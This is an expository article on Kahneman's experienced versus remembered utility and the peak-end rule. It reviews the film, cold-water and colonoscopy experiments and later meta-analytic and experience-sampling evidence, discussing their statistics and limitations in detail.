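# Experienced and remembered utility, and the peak-end rule

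## Four meanings of utility and how experiences are measured

Experienced utility is the pleasure or pain a person feels from moment to moment during an experience. Remembered utility is how good or bad the person later judges the experience to have been. The two can differ, and much of what psychologists know about the difference goes back to work that Daniel Kahneman and several collaborators began publishing in the early 1990s. Their best-known result is the peak-end rule, the claim that the average of how a person felt at the most intense moment and at the end of an experience predicts their later judgment of it well. The length of the experience adds little to the prediction. A meta-analysis of 174 effect sizes, *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (2022), found strong support for the rule, although the average over the whole experience had an effect of about the same size.

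People who answer the question "How was your holiday?" are reporting remembered utility, and even an honest answer may not match how the holiday felt at the time. The Association for Psychological Science describes a group of people on a bicycle trip, of whom only 5% expected to be disappointed. During the trip, 61% said they were disappointed, but just a week later only 11% remembered being disappointed. Mitchell, the psychologist who reported such findings, attributed the gap partly to minor distractions that reduce people's enjoyment at the time but that they neither anticipate nor remember.

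Derrick Wirtz and colleagues (2003), in *What to Do on Spring Break?*, compared what students expected of a spring-break trip, what they reported during it and what they remembered afterwards. The students expected and remembered more positive feelings, and also more negative ones, than they reported during the trip. Of the three measures, only the remembered experience directly predicted their wish to take a similar trip again.

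### The terms

The holiday studies compare several quantities that people often don't distinguish in everyday speech, and Kahneman gave them separate names. Moment utility, which some of the papers call instant utility, is how good or bad an experience feels at one instant, usually as the person reports it on a rating scale. Total utility is moment utility summed over the whole experience. Both are forms of experienced utility because they depend only on how the moments felt as they happened.

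Remembered utility comes from a retrospective evaluation, a single overall judgment made after the experience has ended. In *Memory Vs. Experience*, an Association for Psychological Science account of his work, Kahneman distinguished asking people how they feel at a certain moment from asking them "How was it?" Predicted utility is how good or bad a person expects a future experience to be. Decision utility is the value an option has for a person, as shown by their choices. A traveller might look forward to a walking tour, be bored and footsore for most of it, then describe it as wonderful and book it again. For this traveller, the tour has high predicted, remembered and decision utility but low total utility.

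Kahneman also spoke of two selves. The experiencing self is the person living through each moment, and the remembering self is the person judging those moments afterwards. In *Back to Kahneman*, Read (2024) retells the anecdote Kahneman used to introduce the two selves in a public lecture. A man was listening to a beautiful recording of a symphony when there was a terrible screech at the very end, and he said it had ruined the whole experience. Kahneman replied that it had ruined only the memory, because the man had already enjoyed nearly all of the recording.

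For longer stretches of life, Kahneman (1999) used the term objective happiness, which he defined in *Objective Happiness* as the average of moment utility over a period of time. Researchers compute it from a person's reports of single moments, without using the person's own summary of the period.

### From pleasure to choice and back

Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who set out his theory of utility in 1789, used the word to mean pleasure and pain. Nineteenth-century economists kept this meaning, but their successors gradually came to define utility as the weight an outcome has in a person's decisions. Economists infer this weight from observed choices and then use it to explain choices. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, name two standard arguments for giving up the older meaning. The first is that nobody can observe or measure another person's feelings. The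 second is that nobody needs to, because a rational person who wants pleasant experiences will choose them, so their choices already show which experiences they find pleasant.

A thought experiment in the same paper counters the second argument. A man with profound amnesia owns two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock whenever he takes out the toast. He gasps and pulls back his hand, but by the next morning he has forgotten the shock and is indifferent between the toasters. The toasters have the same decision utility for him but very different experienced utilities. An economist who saw only his choices would conclude that the shock did not matter to him.

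The case is extreme, and by itself it shows only that people's choices can, in principle, fail to match their experience. Kahneman and colleagues went on to argue that this also happens in people with normal memories, because people choose by what they remember and their memories are biased in regular ways. Kahneman revived Bentham's sense of "utility" but departed from him by separating experience from choice. As Read points out, Bentham regarded what people choose as a direct index of their pleasure. He even proposed money as a measure, on the grounds that two pleasures count as equal if a man would as soon have one as the other.

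### How researchers measure moments

The revival depended on an answer to the first argument, that feelings are private and so cannot be measured. Kahneman and colleagues replied that loudness and felt temperature are just as private, and that psychologists have measured both for decades. When experimenters increase the physical strength of a stimulus, the sensation people report rises along a curve that has a similar shape from person to person. The pleasure of drinking sugar solutions and the pain of electric shocks also follow orderly curves of this kind.

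Adding up moments also requires a scale with a zero point, at which an experience is neither good nor bad. Without one, it is unclear whether five more minutes at a given rating should raise or lower the total. Kahneman and colleagues held that feelings have such a point, as the sensation of temperature does, and they cited a standard demonstration. A person puts one hand in a pail of warm water and the other in slightly warmer water, and after a while reports that both hands feel neither hot nor cold. The temperature that produces this neutral sensation varies with the circumstances, but the sensation stays the same, so it can serve as a fixed reference point.

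In the laboratory, people usually report moment utility on a dial or slider. In *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes* (Fredrickson and Kahneman, 1993), people watching short films moved a sliding knob that controlled a row of 15 coloured lights above the screen. With the knob in the centre, only a yellow light came on, for neutral feelings. Sliding it to the right lit up to seven green lights, one after another, for positive feelings, and sliding it to the left lit up to seven red ones for negative feelings. The experimenter asked viewers to move the knob as often as necessary to match how they felt, and a computer recorded its mean position every second. Where a slider is impractical, researchers ask for a number at fixed intervals, such as once a minute during a medical procedure.

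Outside the laboratory, researchers usually use experience sampling, asking people at intervals during daily life how they feel at that moment. In the 1990s participants carried a preprogrammed beeper and noted down their current experience when it sounded. Kahneman, Diener and Schwarz, in the *Preface* to a volume on the psychology of pleasure and pain, expected real-time methods to become the standard for measuring wellbeing, and proposed that nations use them to monitor the pleasure and pain of samples of their citizens. According to Read, Kahneman also made extensive use of the day reconstruction method, in which people think back over a day episode by episode. This method relies on memory, though the memories are recent.

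Reporting feelings during an experience could change the experience or the later judgment of it. Kahneman and colleagues cite several studies in which reporting made little or no difference to the later judgment. Read's doubt, that ratings may miss part of what a moment is like, is harder to resolve. Someone asked "How happy are you?" at a party may report the happiness that comes from the party and leave out a worry about a medical result that is also on their mind. A patient who rates pain may also feel fear, hope or curiosity, which a pain scale does not record. If the ratings leave out such feelings, adding them up does not give the total utility.

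### How researchers measure summaries

The simplest measure of remembered utility is a rating. After each film, Fredrickson and Kahneman asked viewers "Overall, how much pleasure did you experience during the film you just saw?", or the same question about displeasure or discomfort. Viewers answered by marking a 100-millimetre line that ran from none at all to a great deal.

Viewers could take "how much" in such a question to mean "how strongly at the worst point" and ignore the length of the film because of the wording. In a second study, the researchers therefore asked participants to rank the unpleasant clips instead of rating them. Participants were to help put together a videotape for future viewers, and to rank the clips with the aim of keeping the overall unpleasantness for those viewers as low as possible. The length of a clip clearly matters to that task, so an ambiguous question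 cannot explain why a participant disregards it.

A third measure is the choice people make when researchers put them through two experiences and then ask which they would rather repeat, as in the cold-water study of 1993. Strictly, this choice reveals decision utility, but it is also evidence about remembered utility, assuming that people choose the experience they remember more favourably.

### Duration neglect, temporal monotonicity and the peak-end rule

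Researchers who have a record of each moment of an experience and a person's summary of the whole can ask how the person gets from one to the other. The obvious possibility is that people add up the moments. Fredrickson and Kahneman explain the appeal of this idea with a course of painful daily injections. Anyone who agrees that nine injections are worse than seven by the pain of the eighth and ninth has accepted that overall suffering is a sum. For a continuous experience, the sum is the area under the curve of moment utility over time.

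Adding up the utility of each moment satisfies temporal monotonicity, the principle that extra painful moments make an episode worse and extra pleasant moments make it better. Fredrickson and Kahneman regard this principle as having the force of logic. It covers mild pain as well as severe pain, so an extra minute of slight discomfort still makes an episode worse.

Averaging is the main alternative. Here each moment receives a weight and the weights add up to one, whatever the length of the episode. If u₁, u₂, …, uₙ are the moment utilities at equal intervals and w₁, w₂, …, wₙ are the weights, then

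summary = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ, with w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ = 1.

An episode of constant discomfort gets the same summary whether it lasts ten minutes or an hour. Temporal monotonicity can also fail, because adding a moment that is bad, but less bad than the rest, moves the average towards zero.

The peak-end rule is a special case in which most moments have no weight at all:

summary = (peak + end) / 2,

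where the peak is the most intense moment utility in the episode and the end is the final one.

If people judge in this way, their judgments will show duration neglect, the finding that the length of an experience has little or no separate effect on its retrospective evaluation. Length can still have an indirect effect. Many unpleasant experiences get worse as they go on, so a longer one may reach a higher peak and finish at a worse point, and people may judge it more harshly for those reasons. Duration neglect requires only that length add almost nothing to the prediction of people's judgments once the researcher has accounted for how the moments felt. A test of it therefore needs the moment-by-moment record as well as the retrospective evaluations.

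### The series 2-5-8 and 2-5-8-4

An early experiment by Carol Varey and Kahneman, published in 1992 and summarised by Fredrickson and Kahneman, shows that the rules can conflict. Subjects read about another person who had gone through an unpleasant episode, such as standing in an uncomfortable position or listening to loud drilling, and had rated the discomfort every 5 minutes on a scale from 0 to 10. They then gave an overall evaluation of each episode. The episodes lasted 15 to 35 minutes and differed in how bad the discomfort was and whether it rose or fell.

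Two of the episodes were identical for the first 15 minutes. One then stopped, and the other continued for 5 more minutes at a lower level of discomfort.

| Ratings | Length | Sum | Mean | Peak | End | (Peak + end) / 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-5-8 | 15 minutes | 15 | 5 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 2-5-8-4 | 20 minutes | 19 | 4.75 | 8 | 4 | 6 |

By the sum, the longer episode is worse, as temporal monotonicity requires, because it contains everything in the shorter one plus 5 more minutes of discomfort. Yet subjects reliably judged it less aversive. They could not have been allowing for pain that lingered after a bad ending, because in the descriptions the person recovered as soon as the episode ended.

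The peak-end score fits this judgment, falling from 8 to 6, but so does the ordinary mean, which falls from 5 to 4.75. This pair of episodes is therefore evidence against addition, but it doesn't distinguish the peak-end rule from a plain average. Adding any rating above 0 to 2-5-8 raises the sum, while the mean falls only if the new rating is below 5 and the peak-end score falls if it is below 8. A fourth rating between 5 and 8 would therefore have separated the two rules. For the series 2-5-8-6, the mean would rise to 5.25 and the peak-end score would drop to 7, so the rules would differ on whether the extra 5 minutes had made the episode worse.

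The stronger support for the peak-end rule comes from the whole set of episodes. Peak and end together accounted for 94% of the variance in the overall evaluations, and duration accounted for a further 3%. The effect of duration was statistically significant, so the subjects did not ignore length entirely, but it was very small given that the longest episode lasted more than twice as long as the shortest. The 94% figure needs some caution because it comes from a later reanalysis of data that Varey and Kahneman had already published. It shows how closely the rule fits those evaluations, but it does not test a prediction made in advance.

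The subjects in the experiment also judged another person's ratings rather than remembering a feeling of their own, so their neglect of duration must have come from how they combined the information. It was still unclear whether people treat their own past pains and pleasures the same way. People's judgments depended on how they were asked, too. Kahneman and colleagues report that most people follow the peak-end rule when they judge hypothetical episodes one at a time. In unpublished experiments, they asked people to choose directly between a short episode and a longer one with added discomfort, and nearly everyone chose the short one. People agree that duration matters once their attention is on it, but they mostly leave it out when they evaluate a single episode.

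## The film, cold-water and colonoscopy experiments

Between 1993 and 2003, Kahneman and his collaborators published four papers on how people judge their own feelings after watching short films, holding a hand in cold water or undergoing a painful medical procedure.

### Short and long films

In their first film study, Fredrickson and Kahneman showed 32 students at Berkeley six pleasant clips and six unpleasant ones. The pleasant clips included penguins diving off a glacier and a puppy playing with a flower. The unpleasant ones included footage of Holocaust victims and a medical film of an amputation. None of the clips had a plot. The main images appeared in the first moments and stayed much the same until the end, so a longer version gave viewers more of the same.

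Each clip had a short version, averaging about 30 seconds, and a long version, averaging about 90 seconds. The short version was roughly the first third of the long one. Every student saw half of the clips in short versions and half in long versions, moving the slider throughout and giving an overall rating after each clip.

Longer exposure made the unpleasant clips feel worse. On the slider, which ran from −7 to 7, the worst moment averaged −3.3 in the short versions and −4.6 in the long ones. Overall displeasure also rose, from 55 to 65 on the 100-millimetre line. The higher overall ratings could reflect the length itself or only the worse moments in the longer clips.

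If viewers had added up the moments, length should have affected their overall ratings more than it affected any single moment, because a sum grows with time as well as with intensity. Instead, length had a correlation of 0.41 with the intensity of the worst moment and only 0.26 with the overall rating, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Fredrickson and Kahneman concluded that the rise in displeasure during the clips fully explained the effect of length.

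Length made no reliable difference to the overall ratings of the pleasant clips, which averaged 50 for the short versions and 53 for the long ones. Two of the six clips scored lower in the long version. Viewers gave 51 to the 29-second film of waves breaking on a beach and 45 to the 100-second version. The average slider position stayed on the positive side throughout, so the extra time was mildly pleasant and the lower rating was contrary to temporal monotonicity. However, only 16 students saw each version, so a gap of this size for a single clip could easily be chance.

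For each viewer, the researchers also calculated how strongly the overall ratings correlated with the slider ratings and with the length of the clips. They then averaged these correlations across viewers.

| Correlation with the overall rating | Pleasant clips | Unpleasant clips |
|---|---|---|
| Peak | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| End (last 10 seconds) | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Peak and end combined | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Length | 0.13 | 0.25 |
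| Length, with peak and end held constant | 0.06 | −0.02 |

With peak and end held constant, length predicted almost nothing, as duration neglect implies. Fredrickson and Kahneman advised caution about this result because each viewer contributed data on only six clips of each kind, and because a longer clip gives people more time to reach an extreme, so the peak partly reflects length. They put more trust in the overall pattern, in which length had small and inconsistent effects on ratings of pleasant clips and, for unpleasant clips, affected moment-by-moment ratings more than overall ratings.

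The films gave weaker support to the peak-end rule's claim that the ending has special weight. In the unpleasant clips, peak and end had a correlation of 0.91. Once the researchers held the peak constant, the end added nothing to the prediction, and the peak alone predicted better than the two combined. The end made a separate contribution only for the pleasant clips, and a modest one. The researchers also calculated each viewer's average feeling over a clip. This average gave them no new information, and they kept peak and end as the more economical measures, so the study doesn't rule out that viewers were judging the clips by their average feeling.

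The students could tell the long clips from the short ones, though they estimated that the long clips lasted twice as long when the true ratio was about three. The study's design should also have drawn their attention to time. The clips came in two clearly different lengths, and the students rated each clip as soon as it stopped, when any impatience for it to end would still have been fresh.

In the second film study, 96 students ranked the same clips without using a slider. Half knew about the ranking task before they watched, and the others learned of it afterwards. For the unpleasant clips, the correlation between length and rank was 0.24 among students who knew in advance and 0.12 among those who did not, but the difference did not reach conventional statistical significance. Fredrickson and Kahneman thought the condition without warning was closer to ordinary life, since people seldom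 go through an experience intending to evaluate it later. Results were similar with and without the slider, which suggests that reporting feelings from moment to moment does not cause duration neglect.

None of the clips lasted much more than two minutes, and the researchers warned against applying the result to experiences that last for days or months. They gave the example of prison. If convicts adjust to prison from year to year, a longer sentence might come to seem less bad as a whole, but the film studies cannot show whether it does.

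### Cold water

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, tested whether people would choose more pain over less, which does not follow merely from their giving duration little weight in ratings. Each of 32 male students at the University of California went through two trials. In the short trial he held one hand in 14 °C water, which is moderately painful, for 60 seconds. In the long trial he held the other hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for another 30 seconds while hidden pumps gradually warmed the water by about 1 °C. For most students the water was still painful at the end, but clearly less so.

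The researchers varied the order of the trials and the hand used in each. They said that the study was about differences between the two hands, and gave no hint that the trials would differ in any other way. After each trial the student spent seven minutes on a personality questionnaire. He expected a third trial, and the researchers asked him which of the first two he would choose to repeat. They asked this once about a paid trial the next day and once about the trial he was about to do, and they replaced two students whose answers conflicted. No third trial took place.

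During both trials the students turned a dial to report their discomfort on a scale from 0 to 14. After 60 seconds the average was 8.4 in the short trial and 8.3 in the long one, so the first 60 seconds felt about the same in both. By the end of the long trial, discomfort had fallen by an average of 2.65 points, to about 5.7. If the rating at 60 seconds stands for the peak, the peak-end score is about 8.4 for the short trial and 7.0 for the long one, although the long trial is worse when discomfort is summed over time.

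Of the 32 students, 22 chose to repeat the long trial. Students trying to minimize their pain would have chosen the short one, and students who could not tell the trials apart should have split about evenly. The preference for the long trial was stronger among students who felt more relief as the water warmed. Of the 21 whose discomfort fell by 2 points or more, 17 chose the long trial, compared with 5 of the 11 who felt little or no relief.

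These 11 students' discomfort was about the same at its worst and at the end in both trials, so the peak-end rule predicts that they would be roughly indifferent between the two. If they had given much weight to duration, nearly all of them should have preferred the short trial, which spared them 30 seconds of almost undiminished discomfort. Six preferred the short trial and five preferred the long one. The group is too small to establish indifference, but the split fits the peak-end rule better than the idea that the students added up their pain over time.

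Kahneman and colleagues suspected that using the dial might draw attention to the worst and final moments, so they repeated the experiment without it. This time 24 of 37 students chose the long trial. Random choice would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in ten, so the repetition alone is not strong evidence. Across both versions, 46 of 69 students chose the long trial, and random choice would produce a split at least that uneven less than one time in a hundred.

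After choosing, the students in the first version reported, on average, that the long trial had caused less overall discomfort and had been easier to cope with than the short one. They also tended to say that it had been less cold at its coldest, although the lowest water temperature was the same in both. Kahneman and colleagues called these judgments "simply wrong". Because the students had already chosen, they may have adjusted their answers to agree with their choice.

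Of the 32 students, 17 knew that the long trial had lasted longer, nine noticed no difference, and six thought it had been shorter. Knowing the difference seems to have had little influence on their choices. The students' choices had a correlation of only 0.16 with their comparisons of length, against 0.80 with their comparisons of overall discomfort. At least 7 of the 22 students who chose the long trial must have known that it was longer, because only 15 students misjudged the length. After comparing the durations, one student muttered that his choice didn't seem to make much sense.

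Kahneman and colleagues treat the preference as a mistake. No student mentioned any advantage of the long trial that would have justified the extra pain. The researchers also doubted that anyone offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have preferred to keep his hand in slowly warming water, though they did not test this. They thought the students trusted their memories and chose to repeat the trial they remembered as less bad. They also saw that the result raised a problem of consent in medicine, because a doctor could lengthen a procedure just to improve the patient's memory of it.

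The researchers still expected duration to matter when an experience lasts much longer or shorter than people anticipated. They also thought that the speed of an improvement, or the first moments of an episode, could sometimes shape people's overall memory of it. The participants were all young men in moderate pain for a minute or a minute and a half.

### Patients' memories of two procedures

Medical procedures offered a test with more serious pain, a much wider range of durations and more varied participants. Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996) studied 154 patients having a colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a flexible viewing tube through the large bowel, and 133 having lithotripsy, which breaks up kidney stones with shock waves. The patients rated their pain every minute during the procedure and afterwards judged the total amount of pain they had felt.

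A blog post by Shadmehr (2013) gives the figures. The colonoscopies took between 4 and 67 minutes and the lithotripsies between 18 and 51. Patients' judgments of total pain an hour after the procedure had a correlation of about 0.6 with peak pain and about 0.4 with pain at the end, which Redelmeier and Kahneman measured over the last 3 minutes. Peak and end pain together had a correlation of about 0.67 with the judgments. Duration did not predict the judgments, even though the researchers had asked about total pain and some colonoscopies had lasted more than ten times as long as others.

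A correlation of 0.67 means that peak and end accounted for about 45% of the variance in patients' judgments. The fit was much closer for Varey and Kahneman's written episodes, but those subjects could see the discomfort ratings, while patients have to remember their pain. Patients may also use the scale differently, with one rating as a 7 what another would rate as a 5, and a rating once a minute can miss the true peak.

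According to Shadmehr, pain was higher at the start of a colonoscopy than at the end, whereas in lithotripsy it was low for the first few minutes and ended higher. Peak and end pain predicted the judgments in both procedures, so the result does not depend on one pattern of pain.

The final minutes also don't seem to matter only because they are freshest in the patients' minds. Some of the patients judged the total pain again six months after colonoscopy or a year after lithotripsy, when any effect of recency should have worn off. Their judgments still had a correlation of about 0.4 with the pain at the end, and about 0.65 with peak and end pain together.

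In an earlier sample of 101 colonoscopy patients, whose procedures lasted between 4 and 69 minutes, the doctor and the nurse each judged the patient's overall discomfort without seeing the patient's ratings. Kahneman and colleagues report that these judgments were also related to the pain at its worst and at the end, but not to how long the procedure took.

All of these results come from procedures whose endings the researchers did not control. An examination with a painful ending may have been more difficult from the beginning, or have differed in some other way that the patient remembered. To find out whether the ending itself changes the memory, researchers had to alter the ending.

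### The randomised colonoscopy trial

In *Memories of colonoscopy*, Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003) randomly assigned 682 outpatients, recruited in 1994 and 1995, to one of two procedures. About half had a standard colonoscopy. For the others, the doctor let the tip of the instrument rest in the rectum for up to 3 minutes before taking it out, which is uncomfortable, but less so than when the instrument is moving through the bowel.

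The researchers put each patient's group assignment in a sealed envelope, which the staff opened only when the colonoscope had reached its farthest point, so the doctors could not treat the two groups differently before then. Nobody told the patients which group they were in, and during the extra minutes the staff stayed in position and behaved as before. Patients rated their pain from 0 to 10 every minute. Once any drugs had worn off, they rated the total discomfort on a 10-centimetre line and ranked the colonoscopy among eight unpleasant experiences, such as an average visit to the dentist or two days in bed with flu.

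| Average | Standard | Extended |
|---|---|---|
| Peak pain | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Pain in the last 3 minutes | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Pain over the whole procedure | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Length in minutes | 26.8 | 27.6 |
| Remembered discomfort (0 to 10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Rank among eight experiences (8 is worst) | 4.6 | 4.1 |

The extension made the last minutes less painful and left the peak almost unchanged. Patients in the extended group remembered about 10% less discomfort and ranked the colonoscopy as less unpleasant, and both differences were statistically significant. In the extended group, 8% ranked it as the worst of the eight experiences, compared with 14% of the standard group. Nearly nine in ten patients in each group had received midazolam, a sedative that can impair memory, but the difference in remembered discomfort stayed the same when the researchers adjusted for medication.

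Judging by the averages, the two groups in this trial suffered about the same total pain. Total pain is roughly the average rating multiplied by the length of the procedure, which comes to 3.7 × 26.8, or about 99, in the standard group and 3.5 × 27.6, or about 97, in the extended group. Multiplying group averages gives only an approximation, but it should be close here because the intensity of patients' pain had almost no correlation with the length of their procedures. The averages therefore do not support the impression, which accounts of the trial can easily give, that patients preferred a procedure that hurt more in total, as people did in the cold-water experiment.

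The extra minutes added only a little pain for each patient who had them. Three minutes at a rating of 1.7 add about 5 to a total of nearly 100. The extended group also reported slightly less pain in the first and middle parts of the procedure. These differences were not statistically significant, but they offset the added pain. The trial is therefore good evidence that a gentler ending leaves a better memory when total pain is about equal. It does not show that patients prefer more total pain, and no patient experienced both versions and then chose between them.

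The trial also supports the peak-end rule less strongly than its main result suggests. Across all the patients, average pain over the whole procedure was the best predictor of remembered discomfort, with a correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.44 for peak pain and 0.33 for pain in the last 3 minutes. The correlation was 0.32 for the first 3 minutes and 0.40 for the middle 3. These figures give no sign that the ending had a special effect on memory, and they leave room for explanations based on average pain.

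The difference between the groups also doesn't distinguish the peak-end rule from the plain average. The peak-end rule predicts a gap of about 0.45 points in remembered discomfort, and the plain average predicts 0.2. The observed gap was 0.5, with a margin of error of nearly 0.4 in either direction, so both predictions fall within the margin.

The evidence for duration neglect was stronger. The length of the procedure had a correlation of 0.10 with remembered discomfort, which is unlikely to be chance in a sample of this size but accounts for only about 1% of the variation between patients. Among patients who had received no drugs, the correlation was 0.01.

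### Did the patients come back?

The trial's main purpose was to test whether a better memory of a colonoscopy would make patients more willing to have another, since screening for bowel cancer depends on people returning. Redelmeier and colleagues followed the patients through Ontario's medical billing records for a median of 5.3 years. In the extended group 53% had another colonoscopy, compared with 48% in the standard group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers planned the sample to give an 80% chance of detecting a 10% change in return rates, so they could easily have missed a smaller effect.

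The difference became significant when the researchers adjusted for whether patients had had a colonoscopy before, why they were having this one and whether it found anything abnormal. The odds of returning were then 1.41 times as high in the extended group (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.96). The researchers had good reason to adjust, because by chance the standard group contained more patients with a previous colonoscopy, more who had come for a follow-up and more with abnormal findings, all of whom were more likely to return anyway. But they selected the three factors by testing which ones predicted returning in the same data, and the interval only just excludes no effect. The evidence that the extension brought patients back is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it improved their memories.

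Patients' memories of the colonoscopy predicted whether they returned. Of those who had ranked it the worst of the eight experiences, 45% came back, compared with 64% of those who had ranked it the least bad. None of the pain ratings taken during the procedure significantly predicted returning. This fits the idea that people choose by remembered utility, although patients who disliked the colonoscopy for other reasons, such as embarrassment, might also have ranked it badly and stayed away.

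The extension seemed to matter most for patients who had little other reason to return. Among the 426 patients with at most one of the three factors that predicted returning, 43% of the extended group returned, compared with 32% of the standard group. That is one additional return for every nine patients given the extension. Among the other 256 patients, the rates were 72% and 71%. Not every patient needed another colonoscopy, and the researchers did not know what doctors had advised each patient afterwards.

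## How far the pattern holds across pleasures, pains and everyday life

The films, the cold water and the medical procedures each involved mainly one kind of feeling, and few lasted more than an hour. Many everyday experiences last longer and mix pleasure with discomfort. Researchers have since tested the peak-end rule on weeks of daily life, small gifts, holidays, a virtual-reality film and childbirth, with uneven results.

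On average, the tests support the rule. In the meta-analysis *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, Balca Alaybek and seven co-authors found a pooled correlation of 0.581 between the peak-end measure and people's retrospective evaluations (95% confidence interval 0.487 to 0.661). Peak and end accounted for about a third of the variance in the evaluations. They predicted the evaluations better than an experience's first episode, least intense episode, trend or variability did. Duration had almost no effect, and only the overall average predicted the evaluations about as well as peak and end.

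The result doesn't seem to depend on one type of study. An earlier version of the analysis, Alaybek's *A Meta-analysis of the Peak-End Rule and its Boundary Conditions* (2020), used 85 studies that reported a peak effect and 95 that reported an end effect. The correlation was 0.57, and it held up across most of the differences between participants, concepts and methods that Alaybek examined.

### What a pooled correlation can show

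The pooled correlation, an average of the correlations from separate studies, is good evidence that in many settings people who report a worse peak and ending also give a worse summary. It is much weaker evidence that the peak and ending caused the summary.

Peak-end scores and averages can be hard to tell apart, partly because the peak and the end also count toward the average. Someone who feels cheerful for most of a week will probably have a very good best day and a fairly good last day. If people judged their weeks only by the average, their judgments would still correlate with how they felt on those two days. Cojuharenco and Ryvkin show in *Peak-End rule versus average utility* that the two rules can rank experiences similarly, particularly when people differ in how they perceive the same thing and when their impressions persist from one moment to the next.

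People's rating habits can also raise the correlation. A person who tends to give high ratings will give them both during the experience and afterwards, whatever happened. Randomised experiments such as the colonoscopy trial avoid both problems, but many studies of everyday life are observational.

The confidence interval describes the uncertainty about the average correlation, so the correlation for a particular kind of experience can fall well outside it.

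### Four weeks of happiness

One partial remedy is to include the average in the calculation and see whether the peak and end still add anything. Some earlier studies of everyday life found that the peak, the end or both did, while others found that neither did. Most of these studies had fewer than 80 participants, which is too few to detect a small effect.

*If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!* (Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues, 2025) used much more data, with 131,575 reports from 1,889 people in four experience-sampling samples from Germany and Poland. Four or five times a day for about four weeks, participants rated from 1 to 6 how strongly they agreed that they felt happy, either at that moment or during their most recent activity. The researchers took each person's highest rating as the peak and the last as the end.

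After the four weeks, all participants rated the statement "In general, I feel happy". In three of the samples, the researchers also randomly assigned each person one of two other questions. One asked them to rate the statement "Over the past 4 weeks, I felt happy". The other asked them to estimate their average response to the happiness question in the surveys they had filled in.

For the general statement, the summary had a correlation of 0.48 with the best moment and 0.51 with the last moment, close to the correlations in the meta-analysis. But once the average of all the reports was included, the weights of peak and end fell to 0.13 and 0.14. A weight of 0.13 means that, of two people with the same average and ending, one whose peak is a standard deviation higher will have a summary 0.13 standard deviations higher. Most of the original correlation therefore came from what peaks and endings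 share with the average.

The researchers repeated the analysis with the best and last days, and again with the best and last weeks. The table gives the weight of the peak, then the weight of the end, with an asterisk marking statistically significant weights.

| Peak and end measured as | "In general" | "Over the past 4 weeks" | Estimated average response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single moments | 0.13\*, 0.14\* | 0.02, 0.10\* | 0.01, 0.04 |
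| Days | 0.19\*, 0.14\* | −0.07, 0.06 | 0.15\*, 0.04 |
| Weeks | 0.17\*, 0.13\* | −0.04, 0.20\* | 0.21\*, 0.05 |

Ten of the 18 weights were significant, and every one was smaller than the weight of the average in the same calculation (0.40 to 0.67). Adding the best and last moments raised the share of variance explained from 45.7% to 48.1% for the general statement, but only from 54.9% to 55.1% for the estimated average response.

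The wording of the question clearly affected how much peaks and endings counted. They counted most consistently when people described their happiness in general, perhaps because people answer such a familiar question quickly and without searching their memories. When people had to estimate their average response, single moments had no detectable effect, and the answers followed the true average most closely. Scharbert and colleagues suggest that researchers could get more accurate summaries by referring people to concrete occasions. However, they did not predict these differences, and the largest sample, with more than half of the participants, answered only the general statement.

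The general statement is also an odd test of the peak-end rule, because it isn't about a particular episode. Someone whose life has improved during the month has good reason to give the latest days extra weight when saying how happy they are in general. Scharbert and colleagues make this point, and say such an effect may be a reasonable inference rather than a bias.

They also concluded that peaks and endings matter more when they cover longer periods. The table only partly supports this, because the weight of the end in the general statement hardly changed from moments to weeks. Part of the pattern may also be statistical. Someone who answered all 140 surveys in the more intensive samples contributed one report to the peak moment but 35 to the peak week, a quarter of the data in the average. Ratings of single moments were also coarse. The best moment averaged 5.49 on a scale that stopped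 at 6, so most people's peaks were nearly the same and could not explain much of the difference between their summaries. It is still plausible that people treat a wonderful week as better evidence about their month than a wonderful minute.

The results for happiness did not fully carry over to other feelings. Peaks affected summaries of anxiety more than endings did, and endings had no effect on summaries of stress.

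### Good weeks and bad weeks

The difference between happiness and anxiety fits an asymmetry that Yoav Ganzach and Einat Yaor reported in 2019. They started from evidence that people remember negative information better than positive. If so, people looking back on the unpleasant side of a week should be able to pick out its worst day. Pleasant days are harder to tell apart in memory, so people summarising the pleasant side should rely on the day they recall most easily, which is usually the last. Ganzach and Yaor therefore predicted that summaries of positive feelings would follow endings more, and peaks less, than summaries of negative feelings.

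They tested this in two groups, measuring positive and negative feelings on separate scales. The first group, mostly students, rated feelings such as enthusiasm and distress every evening for five days and then rated the week as a whole. The second group, American adults from a national survey, reported by telephone on seven evenings how often they had felt each emotion on a longer list. On the last evening, they also answered the same questions about the past week. The table gives the weight of each measure in the weekly summary.

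| | Students, positive | Students, negative | Adults, positive | Adults, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the days | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Last day | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 | −0.01 |
| Most intense day | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.21 |

With only 162 students, the differences between positive and negative feelings could have been chance, but among the 1,812 adults they were far too large for that. The last day mattered only for summaries of positive feelings and the most intense day only for summaries of negative ones, so neither followed the full peak-end rule. In both groups, the average of the days had by far the largest weight.

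The adults described their last day and their whole week in the same interview, so their mood that evening could have influenced both answers and made the last day look more important. But mood should have affected the negative answers too, and the last day had no weight in those. A more serious limitation is that a rating of a whole day is already a summary from memory. The students had also reported their feelings at random moments during the day. When Ganzach and Yaor used these reports, the worst moment of the week still helped to predict the negative summary, but the last moment predicted neither summary. An "ending" that influences how people remember a week may therefore have to be longer than a moment.

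Scharbert and colleagues' findings agree with this where the questions are most alike. Their statement about the past four weeks is the closest to Ganzach and Yaor's question about the past week. When people responded to that statement, the last moment and the last week affected remembered happiness, but the peak did not.

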